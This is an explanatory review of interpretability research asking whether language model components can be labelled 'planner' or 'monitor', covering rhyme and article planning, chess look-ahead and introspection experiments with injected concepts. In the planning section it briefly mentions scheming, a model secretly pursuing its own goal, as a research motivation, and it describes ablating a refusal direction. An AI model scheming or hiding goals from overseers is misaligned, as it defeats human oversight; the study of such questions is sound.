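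They suggest that explanations may not need to be unique if people only want to use them to predict or control a network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics similarly describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Several labels could likewise track the same component. Problems arise when someone acts on the assumption that only one component has a given function. If an engineer removes "the planner" from a model and another component can also plan, the model may go on planning.

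### Several directions in one head

All of these counts depend on what researchers treat as one component. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, argue that a whole attention head is often too large a unit. They split up the weight matrices that determine what a head reads and writes, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

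Each term in the sum is a channel that measures how much of the direction $u_k$ is in the head's input, multiplies this by the strength $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along the direction $v_k$. The directions within each set are at right angles to one another, so researchers can weaken one channel without changing the others.

Ahmad and colleagues gave each channel a mask value between 0 and 1, and optimised these values to keep the model's predictions close to the originals while using as few channels as possible. They generally replaced whatever a mask removed with activity from a slightly altered prompt, so that later layers would still receive normal input. On the Mary and John task, they report that only a few channels in the name movers mattered, and that a single name mover contains several overlapping subfunctions. On a task about pronouns, some channels consistently pushed the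 model towards "he" or "she", and strengthening or weakening them changed its predictions.

The decomposition alone is no evidence of separate functions, because the same technique splits any matrix, even a random one, into orthogonal channels. Evidence of separate functions has to come from changing one channel and finding a distinct effect on the model's behaviour, as in the pronoun results. The masks are weaker evidence because the optimisation that produces them could favour unusual combinations, as in the search for circuits. Ahmad and colleagues also say that some directions remain hard to interpret.

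If they are right about the name movers, "name mover" describes only one of the things the head does. Removing the head would then also remove its other subfunctions, and a researcher might wrongly attribute every resulting change to the loss of name moving. Similarly, "the planner" might be one channel in a head with several other uses.

Channels might also explain why some heads seem to change roles. H3 could respond to Fact 1 through one channel and Fact 2 through another, with the question determining which is active. It could also use the same channel for both, if earlier layers had already put the requested fact into a common form. Mohapatra and Bassett suggest comparing features across tasks to find out whether a shared head uses different features for each. If H3 uses separate channels, each could have a narrow label that holds under both questions, but the narrowest such label for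 a single shared channel is "carries the fact that the question asks about".

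## The label "planner"

Anthropic illustrates planning in its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku with a rhyming couplet. The researchers supplied the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They concluded that the model had "rabbit" ready before it began the line. A model that produces one token at a time could instead have improvised the line and chosen a rhyme only at the last word.

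The researchers broke the model's activations into features and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words "like a" disappeared too, because the "rabbit" features normally activate other features that prepare a comparison, and "habit" didn't need one. The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the matching word in 70% of cases.

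The future word was readable early, and it influenced both the ending and the words leading up to it. Later studies disagree about how much of this a model must do before it counts as planning. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, also point out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments.

### What counts as planning

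By the loosest standard, a model has planned a word if a probe can read the word from the model's activations before the model outputs it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reject this standard with the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could learn to predict "10" from the activations at "4", because "10" always comes three steps later. But the model only has to add 2 each time, which takes no planning.

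They also tested a less artificial case, in which several models read the opening sentence of a children's story and wrote a next sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 at almost every layer. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model, fewer than 10% of the new sentences contained that other animal. The models may have recomputed the original animal from earlier words, whose activations were unchanged. Either way, the information at the last token had little influence on which animal appeared.

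Their own definition requires a representation of a future word or concept to meet two conditions. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to produce that word later than the next token. In backward planning, it causes the model to produce earlier words that make the planned one fit. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this isn't backward planning.

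Maar and colleagues use the same two terms and a similar standard. They define planning as successful if the representation helps cause the goal word and if the words in between make that word more likely.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) define planning in terms of a single feature, which must directly promote the future word. Subtracting the feature must also change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the future word from the output. They call it improvisation if the feature promotes the word but matters only immediately before it. They label a case "can't say" if the word was already in the prompt or the intervention produced nonsense.

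*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses separate terms for decoding and causation. A "planning-compatible representation" is one from which a probe can decode the coming rhyme much better than it can at other positions. A "causally active planning site" is where swapping in activations from another poem redirects the line towards that poem's rhyme.

| Definition | Must cause the later word or rhyme | Must change the words before it | Those words must suit it |
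|---|---|---|---|
| Planning-compatible representation (Ma and Rui) | No | No | No |
| Causally active planning site (Ma and Rui) | Yes | No | No |
| Planning (Nainani and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Latent planning (Hanna and Ameisen) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Successful planning (Maar and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column matters because almost any strong intervention on a model's activations will change the words that follow, but only some of those changes set up a particular ending.

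The counting example is also a problem for causal experiments, although Hanna and Ameisen use it only against decoding. Suppose a researcher replaces the activations at "4" with those from "14". The model then writes 16, 18 and 20 instead of 6, 8 and 10. The patch changes the number three steps ahead, and the numbers before it change to lead up to the new target. The model passes all three tests in the table, yet it still only adds 2. The definitions exclude this case because they require a representation of something still to come, and the activations at "4" represent a number already on the page. An experiment that only swaps activations can't make that distinction. The distinction is especially hard to make in a couplet, because the second line has to end with a sound that the first line already contains.

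### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen avoid this problem with a task in which the planned word does not appear in the prompt. The prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", and the natural continuation is "an accountant". The model must therefore output "a" or "an" before it outputs the noun that determines which is correct.

They gave 458 such descriptions to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer needed "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105, so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The two smallest models did this. The largest chose the right article more than 80% of the time for both kinds of answer.

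A lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failures. When the researchers supplied the correct article, models above 4 billion parameters gave the expected noun more than 80% of the time. In a similar task about counting animals, the small models calculated the right number but didn't use it early enough to choose the verb, so they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

The researchers used transcoders to find out what the successful models did. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. At the word "is", Qwen-3 14B had active features for "accountant". The "accountant" features activated other features that promote the beginning of that word and features that promote "an".

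The researchers then selected such features automatically for every example. A feature qualified if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the expected noun or had that noun in at least five of the ten examples that activated it most strongly. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. When "an" was correct, zeroing the features made it less likely and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither had much effect when the answer was "a", probably because models write "a" by default. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

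The "accountant" direction may just happen to resemble the direction for "an", and so raise the score of "an". To test this, the researchers changed the "accountant" features while holding all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the features now did harm about as often as good. Most of their influence therefore passes through other features, such as those that promote "an". The model may also treat "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same pattern appears in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is an unlikely unit.

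This is good evidence for planning by the strictest of the standards, although the plan extends only one word past the article. The finding also doesn't hold for every similar task. When the models chose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the researchers found few features for the coming noun, and changing them had little effect.

The result gives less support for calling the features "planners". Hanna and Ameisen remark that these features, like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, "appear to simply represent the planned word", even when the model is not planning. If so, the "accountant" feature should also be active when a model reads about an accountant. It serves a plan in this sentence without being a planner, much as a coin can turn a screw without being a screwdriver. The label "accountant" predicts more of its behaviour than "planner" does. The planning consists of the feature being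 active before the word appears and being connected to the choice between "a" and "an".

### A rhyme that doesn't shape the line

The same Qwen-3 models did much less planning in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines and had each model write the second. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time.

After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", for example, the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Near the end of the second line, features that signal an approaching line ending became active. These made the model attend to the end of the first line, where features for the sound "-ayed" were active, and copy that information forward. The copied features then made "laid" more likely. The rhyme had little effect on the earlier words in the second line.

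The researchers tested for both kinds of planning by intervening at the end of the first line. They suppressed the features for that line's rhyme and strongly activated features from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which the researchers count as forward planning.

Backward planning requires the words before the rhyme to suit the new rhyme too. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from the original line and from the line written under the intervention, then had the model finish each line while they kept pushing it towards the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both, so the intervention had changed the earlier words without making them lead more easily to that rhyme. Such a change could count towards planning by the standard of Nainani and colleagues, but it doesn't by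 Hanna and Ameisen's own.

The test may miss weak backward planning, because a strong push towards the new rhyme could hide a small contribution from the line itself. Without the push, the model gave the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time in the original lines and nearly 60% in the altered ones. The researchers had selected couplets in which the original line already rhymed, which inflates the first figure and makes the gap weaker evidence that the wording matters.

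They did find hints of planning over shorter distances. In some couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", became active shortly before the phrase "in the night". Boosting such features in ordinary stories sometimes produced a suitable phrase, as in "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the feature's word, made sense and had wording adapted to it.

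### Rhyme information at the line break

In the Haiku study, the "rabbit" features were active at the line break. Ma and Rui looked for rhyme information at the same place in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

In the largest model of each family, a probe trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on 200 predicted the rhyming word clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. This information about a later word isn't present in all text. The rhyming words came about eight tokens after the line break, and on ordinary prose, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

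To find out whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui also patched activations between poems. One pair of first lines differed only in the last word, "fright" or "fear". If they inserted activations from the "fear" poem and the model then wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", the patch had succeeded. The table shows how often patches succeeded in each family's largest model when they patched every layer at once.

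| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The line break had a large effect on the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. Patching one layer at a time showed that the last word controlled the rhyme up to about layer 30, and the line break controlled it after that. At the layer where patching the line break had the most effect, it changed the rhyme in 63% of cases.

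The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, because it comes from only five pairs of poems with 20 samples for each. The rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The difference between the models is better supported, because Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors from ten rhyme schemes and found the same pattern.

The researchers traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads that attend from the line break back to the last word. Patching only the route through these heads changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, which is 90% of the 63% peak. No head had a measurable effect by itself, and randomly chosen heads had none even in groups. The 90% figure is rough because the test used only five pairs of poems, and the effect fell to 32% when the researchers patched the 15 heads with the most attention to the last word. But the contrast with random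 heads is good evidence that these heads carry rhyme information to the line break.

The experiment still does not fully support calling the line break a "planning site". It measured whether the final word rhymed, not whether the words before it suited the rhyme. The prompts also supplied the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the model could not adapt those words to the rhyme. Ma and Rui also leave open whether the model normally gets the rhyme from the line break, or is influenced by the line break only when someone inserts a different rhyme there.

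Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens in Gemma3 27B from attending to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model could no longer complete the rhyme well when both were blocked, but with only one blocked it still planned well by their measures, though slightly less well than the intact model. So the line break seems to contribute, but the model can plan without it. Calling the line break "the planning site" would be wrong in the same way as calling one circuit "the circuit" for a task that several circuits can do.

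### Do these studies disagree about the facts?

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". But Ma and Rui found a planning site at the line break in one of 14 models.

The broader study used steering. For two rhymes, such as "-ick" and "-ain", the researchers averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines ending in each. They then added the difference to the activations of a new line:

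$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar{h}_{\text{-ain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{-ick}}\right)$$

Adding $s$ at the last word of a line ending in "brick" made all the models write second lines that rhyme with "rain". Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2, so the results agree on the models that both studies cover.

They disagree about whether steering the activations at the last word reveals a plan. Maar and colleagues treat it as evidence that those activations represent the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui say that such models just keep referring back to the word they have to rhyme with. The counting example supports Ma and Rui's description. If the activations at "brick" record how "brick" sounds, changing them should change the rhyme even in a model that never plans ahead, just as changing "4" to "14" changes the later numbers.

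Maar and colleagues, however, also took second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted the first line and the last word, and had the model supply a new ending. If the model had chosen the earlier words to suit the rhyme, the new ending should often rhyme with "trick" even though the prompt gave no reason to rhyme. In every model, this happened more often than chance. Lines written under steering toward a different rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

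This is evidence of backward planning regardless of where the rhyme information is stored, but a shared theme could explain part of it. Many words that rhyme with "night", such as "light" and "bright", are also related to it in meaning. A first line about the night could lead to a second line about light, and a model given only the second line might then end it with a word like "bright" without any plan to rhyme. The steering vector could carry the theme as well as the sound. Repeating the test with rhyming words that are unrelated in meaning would help separate the effects of theme and sound.

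The results of Maar and colleagues on backward planning seem to conflict with those of Hanna and Ameisen, since both groups studied Qwen3 models, but their tests differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of information about the rhyme and compared the result with chance, so they could detect a slight tendency. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the rhyme and looked for an extra contribution from the line. Weak backward planning could therefore show up in the first test but not in the second. Running both tests on the same couplets would show whether the results really conflict.

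Part of the disagreement is about what a model has to plan to count as a planner. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that met their definition of planning, and features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last step. But they were looking for planning of a specific word. If a model kept track of the sound of "grab it" and chose the word at the end, Nainani and colleagues would call that improvising, while Maar and colleagues could call it planning a rhyme.

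Planning a sound seems easier than planning a word. When Maar and colleagues steered models to end a line with "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, the probability changed by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Steering from one rhyme sound to another had a larger effect. The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore reflect more specific planning than most of these open models show.

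Their question-answering experiments are closer to the "accountant" case. Steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" at the end of a question also shifted its choice from "an" to "a", and similar results appeared in all 23 models. But the steering might have changed the article directly, without going through a planned noun.

A small test on Gemma3 27B examined this with questions whose answer was "are 3" or "is 1". For one question, steering towards 1 produced "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. Adding "is" to the prompt never produced "1", so the verb alone couldn't explain the new number. But this example was unusually good, and on average steering from 3 towards 1 changed the number in only 9% of cases. Steering from 1 towards 3 changed the verb in 53% of cases and never changed the number, which looks more like a direct effect on the verb.

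### Planning in computer code

Nainani and colleagues also applied their definition to 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B could solve. They classified 13 as involving planning and 11 as improvised. The other 36 received neither label.

In one task, the model had to write Python code that sorts pairs by their second item. Python counts from zero, so the code refers to the second item as "1". A feature that promotes "1" was already active while the model was predicting a comma. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead, leaving out the instruction to use the second item. This fits the definition well, since the comma lets the model go on to write the instruction that contains the "1".

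Another example is less convincing. The model had to compute tetrahedral numbers, with the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. According to Nainani and colleagues, it was planning the "2" in that formula as early as the word "find" in the instructions. The instructions for the sorting task begin "Write a function to sort", so these may have begun "Write a function to find", which fits the position they report for the word. If so, the words saying what to find came after "find". Activations at one token can't depend on later tokens, so in that case the feature could not have been planning this formula.

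Suppressing the feature removed the "2" and changed the code before it. The definition is therefore loose enough to count a feature as planning for a task the model hasn't yet seen. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that some features meet both criteria even though only one of the ten tokens they promote most has anything to do with the task.

The labels did predict a result that wasn't used to choose them. The researchers gave the same 24 tasks to the base model, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. This fits the idea that planning makes a task harder, though the planning tasks could also be harder for other reasons.

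### Checking plans against a chessboard

A couplet has many acceptable endings, so nobody knows in advance which one a model should plan. Chess puzzles often have a single best line of play, which researchers can compare with what a network represents. The network's input also doesn't include the later moves, whereas a model completing a couplet is given the first line's rhyme.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that suggests moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They switched off the engine's separate search program, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

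In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's move should influence its decision to move the knight. The researchers changed each position slightly, altering the best move in a way the weaker network mostly missed. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time.

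Patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in this puzzle) in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, excluding the square where the first move lands and the square that had been changed.

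They also found an attention head that often moves information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Cutting that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe could predict the best third move with 92% accuracy.

The evidence that the network uses a future move is more direct here than in most of the couplet studies, because the later move affects the choice of an earlier one. But the puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. The results were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply doesn't land on the same square as the first move. And the network might recognise a familiar pattern that includes h4 without working through the moves in order. The comparison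 with a weaker network makes simple patterns a less likely explanation but can't rule out complicated ones.

Later work supports look-ahead but makes it less clear what behavior the label "planner" predicts. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the original tests on puzzles whose solutions a network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead failed or was overridden. Its subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead", indicates that it was overridden. If so, a network could represent a good plan and still play a different move.

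Plans can also be checked in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, because a planned series of pushes either solves the puzzle or doesn't. According to Nainani and colleagues, a 2025 study by Bush and colleagues found that the internal states of a model trained to play Sokoban encode the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle.

### When "planner" is the right word

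The evidence supports saying that some models plan in some tasks. Qwen-3 14B plans a noun when it chooses "an", and Claude 3.5 Haiku planned the endings of at least some of the couplets that Anthropic tested. The chess network uses information about later moves when it solves difficult puzzles. For most of the open models in the couplet studies, "keeps track of the rhyme" is a safer description than "plans", because it fits the steering results without implying that the rhyme shapes the rest of the line.

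"Planner" works less well as a name for a component, because it suggests that the component would also help plan other things, and the studies give little reason to expect that. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that carry rhyme information into the second line. Patching them reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four examples, but the heads that carry rhymes contributed little when the model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise conclude that models learn to plan for particular tasks one by one, without a single mechanism for all of them. The label "carries the first line's rhyme" would better predict what those two heads do.

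The word also implies planning further ahead than anyone has tested in these language models. Hanna and Ameisen study planning partly because of scheming, in which a model secretly works towards a goal of its own. In their tasks and in the couplets, the model plans a word or rhyme that is usually less than a line away. Finding such a plan isn't evidence of a hidden goal, and ablating the features for "rabbit" would not remove a model's ability to pursue one. To justify calling a component "the planner", researchers would have to show that it helps a model prepare for many different outcomes, including ones not used to find it, and that the model plans worse in all of those cases without it.

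## The label "monitor"

Unlike a planner, which is supposed to represent something the model hasn't written yet, a monitor is supposed to register one of the model's own internal states. The label also implies that something later in the network uses that signal.

The first claim can easily be too weak, because every component past the input works on activations and so registers internal states in some sense. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the example of judging whether a text is positive or negative. A model does this by reading its own activations, but nobody would call that monitoring. A monitor has to carry information about the state itself, for example that it is unusual or that the model is guessing, and not just about the text, as a feature that is active on sad text does. Its signal should also change if a researcher alters the state without changing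 the text.

A model's statements about its own confidence aren't enough to show this. A model might say it is 60% sure of a date because it can tell from the question that the date is medieval, and questions about medieval dates are usually hard. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, cites a case study in which one mechanism distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and separate mechanisms retrieved facts about the people. Such a model doesn't need to check what it has retrieved to say correctly that it doesn't know someone.

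### Reporting an injected concept

Lindsey tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect changes he made to their activations. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In injection trials, he added the vector to the activations from just before the question until the end of the answer.

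An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, and named the concept. The report had to come before any mention of the concept, so that the model couldn't infer the injection from its own answer. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the production models reported detecting anything in 100 trials without an injection.

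In many of the failures, the concept still affected the answer. After an injection of "ocean", one answer was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no", which is evidence against the idea that injections simply make "yes" more likely. Random vectors led to reports in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a higher strength. The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

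Lindsey sets four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness:

- accuracy: the model's description of its state is true;
- grounding: the description would change if the state changed;
- internality: the state affects the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written;
- metacognitive representation: the model represents the state as a state, such as "a thought about bread", before describing it.

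The last criterion rules out a model that has only an impulse to write "bread" and happens to be finishing the sentence "I am thinking about". Lindsey tested it only indirectly. An impulse to write "bread" doesn't by itself lead to "yes", so answering "yes" takes a further step. But that step could simply be a rule to say "yes" whenever the activations are unusual.

Another of his experiments is closer to how a model might use such a signal. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept "bread" into the model's activations before that answer, the model more often said it had intended the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the answer didn't have this effect. The model's judgement therefore depends partly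 on its earlier activations.

This effect was strongest just past the middle of the network, whereas the model detected injected concepts best about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation of his results is that the model uses several narrow circuits, some of which may rely on mechanisms unrelated to introspection. If so, searching for "the monitor" would be misguided, because no single component would produce all of these results.

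### A default answer of "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the components behind these reports in Gemma-3 27B, which has 62 layers. Lindsey was one of the researchers. They injected 500 concepts after layer 37. At the strength they mostly used, the model reported an injection in about 39% of injection trials and in no control trials. They propose that it works as follows:

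1. Without an injection, "gate" features in layers 45 to 61 are active and promote the answer "no".
2. An injected concept activates many features in the layers just after the injection. The researchers call these "evidence carriers", and each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger.
3. The evidence carriers suppress the gate features.
4. With the gates suppressed, the model can answer "yes".

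The researchers found these features with transcoders. When they kept the injection but restored 200 gate features to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead ran the model without an injection but set gate features to their values from runs with one, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials.

For the most important gate, they also restored the evidence carriers to their normal values during an injection. This roughly doubled the gate's activation, so the carriers suppress it. No small group of carriers had much effect on detection. The study counts hundreds of thousands of them, and each seems to contribute very little.

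Another possibility is that some concept vectors simply point towards "yes". Macar and colleagues tested this by subtracting one concept's vector from another's and injecting the difference and, separately, its opposite. If detection depended only on how far a vector pointed in one direction, at most one of the two could trigger it. Both triggered it in 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts, so the mechanism must be more complicated.

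The gates seem to control a default answer of "no". Macar and colleagues chose them for promoting "no" over "yes", and many are active just before or during negative answers to questions in general.

The model's training also supports this reading. Gemma without post-training reported an injection in 42.3% of control trials, about as often as in injection trials. In another model, OLMo-3.1 32B, reports became reliable only after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers repeated that kind of training on a smaller scale, and it still worked when they left out any one subject area. Lindsey points out that models don't encounter injections in training, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose. On the selected-effects account, then, reporting injections is probably not the gates' function.

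The evidence carriers as a group are closer to a detector, but some of them seem to be ordinary concept features. One carrier for the concept "granite" responds to geological terms, so it is presumably also active when the model processes text about geology. It helps reveal an injection only because nothing else in the prompt is about rocks.

The model probably reports injections less often than its components register them. When the researchers removed a direction that makes the model refuse requests, detection at a lower strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%.

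### Reporting where the change is

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave models a task that doesn't require them to describe anything. The prompt lists ten numbered words. The researchers either inject a concept at one of them or change nothing, and the model has to answer with the number of the altered position or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model has no text of its own to learn from. The injection changes the activation $h$ at the chosen word to

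$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\, v$$

where $v$ is the concept's vector, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection as a multiple of the activation's own length.

They found two groups of attention heads. The "gate heads" are 32 heads in the middle layers that affect whether the model names a position. An optimiser selected them as a group, much as in the circuit searches described earlier. The "router heads", one or two in a later layer, affect which position the model names. Injecting a concept makes the router heads attend more to the token just after the altered word.

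To separate the two roles, the researchers started from a run without an injection. They replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. The table gives averages over six versions of the task, which used digits, letters or words as labels, in normal or shuffled order.

| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
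|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right position after an injection | 54.5% | 44.3% | 66.0% |
| Answers "none" without an injection | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |
| Answers "none" after an injection | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| The same, with gate heads reset to normal | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| The same, with router outputs also supplied from an injected run | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
| Crossed: names the router heads' position | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
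| Crossed: names the gate heads' position | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |

With the gate heads reset, the model mostly answered "none", even when the router heads had information about a position. When it did name a position in the crossed runs, it usually named the router heads' position. The gate and router heads' roles aren't completely separate, since resetting the router heads also made "none" more common.

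This is good evidence that both labels match what the heads do in this task. Zou and colleagues selected the heads using only digits in normal order, and the same pattern appeared in the other five versions in all three models. They also tested the heads on different concepts and words from those used to select them.

However, the researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary test, so the accuracy figures don't apply to concepts in general. Llama also named a position in 37% of the runs without an injection, which makes it a poor detector. These false reports can't explain its 44% accuracy, though, because if they were spread evenly over ten positions, they would match the correct one in only about 4% of runs.

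The two studies use "gate" for different things. In Gemma-3 27B, the gates are MLP features that promote "no" until an injection suppresses them, and removing whole attention layers had little effect on detection. In the other study, the "gate heads" are attention heads whose outputs after an injection promote naming a position. The tasks may explain the difference. Zou and colleagues alter a single earlier word, so attention has to carry information about it to the end of the prompt. In Lindsey's version, the injected vector is already present at the end of the prompt.

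### Altered activations or just unusual ones

Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my activations are unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so his results can't show which of the two the reports depend on. They added trials in which they altered only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say was related to it.

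When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-3 32B could only choose between an injection and no injection, they often labeled trials with altered text as injections. This is weak evidence against monitoring, because neither option accurately described what had happened. The researchers therefore added a third option for altered text. Llama still performed near chance and chose the injection option too often, while Qwen strongly favored the option that nothing had happened. Gemma-3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three. Macar and colleagues found the gates in this model, so its answers give no reason to think that the circuit identifies injections in particular.

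The test measures answers, though, and a component might register the difference without the model reporting it. Similarly, removing the refusal direction revealed detection that had not shown up in the answers. Singh and colleagues conclude only that success with two options doesn't demonstrate introspection, not that the models lack it.

Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection can be the first stage of introspection. Two of their results also count against the most general kind of anomaly detector. When they injected random vectors of the same length, the models named a position about as often as with no injection. When they replaced a word in the list with the concept word and injected nothing, the models found the replaced word in only 1.0% to 10.7% of trials, depending on the model and the labels.

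Neither comparison is quite fair. The researchers selected the best concepts and the best injection settings for those concepts, but did not do this for the random vectors. A new word in a list of ten unrelated words is also a much milder change than the injections, which were three to six times as long as the activations they altered. In Llama and Gemma, the injection came right after the first layer, where an activation still mostly reflects the word itself, so the models may have been detecting something like a badly corrupted word. A fairer text control would disturb the later activations as much as the injections do.

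### Monitor, detector or switch

A component could respond to an injected concept because it is a monitor of interventions, a detector of unusual activations, or a switch that controls the default answer. Patching alone can't distinguish between these, because patching any component on the path to a "yes" answer can produce a "yes", whatever the component's role.

Reversing the question to "Is your processing free of injected thoughts?" would help. The correct answer after an injection would then be "no". Researchers could combine this question with unusual text and with ordinary questions, and record how the component's activation changes. The table assumes that the model answers the injection questions correctly.

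| Test | Monitor of interventions | Detector of unusual activations | Switch on "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, original question | Responds | Responds | Turns off |
| Injection, reversed question | Responds in the same way | Responds in the same way | Turns on |
| No injection, text that makes activations equally unusual | Doesn't respond | Responds | Follows the answer |
| No injection, ordinary question with the answer "yes" | Doesn't respond | Doesn't respond | Turns off |

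Researchers could then check the result by recording the component's value in a run with the original question and an injection, and inserting that value into a run with the reversed question and no injection. The answer should shift towards "no" if the component signals that something is wrong, and towards "yes" if it is a switch that the injection turned off.

The existing evidence on ordinary questions is mixed. Macar and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Victor Godet, who found that injections in Mistral 22B pushed the answers to control questions, such as whether 1 + 1 = 3, towards "yes" by a similar amount. He also found above-chance detection in a task without yes-or-no answers, so a bias towards "yes" can't be the whole explanation. Lindsey saw no such bias in Claude.

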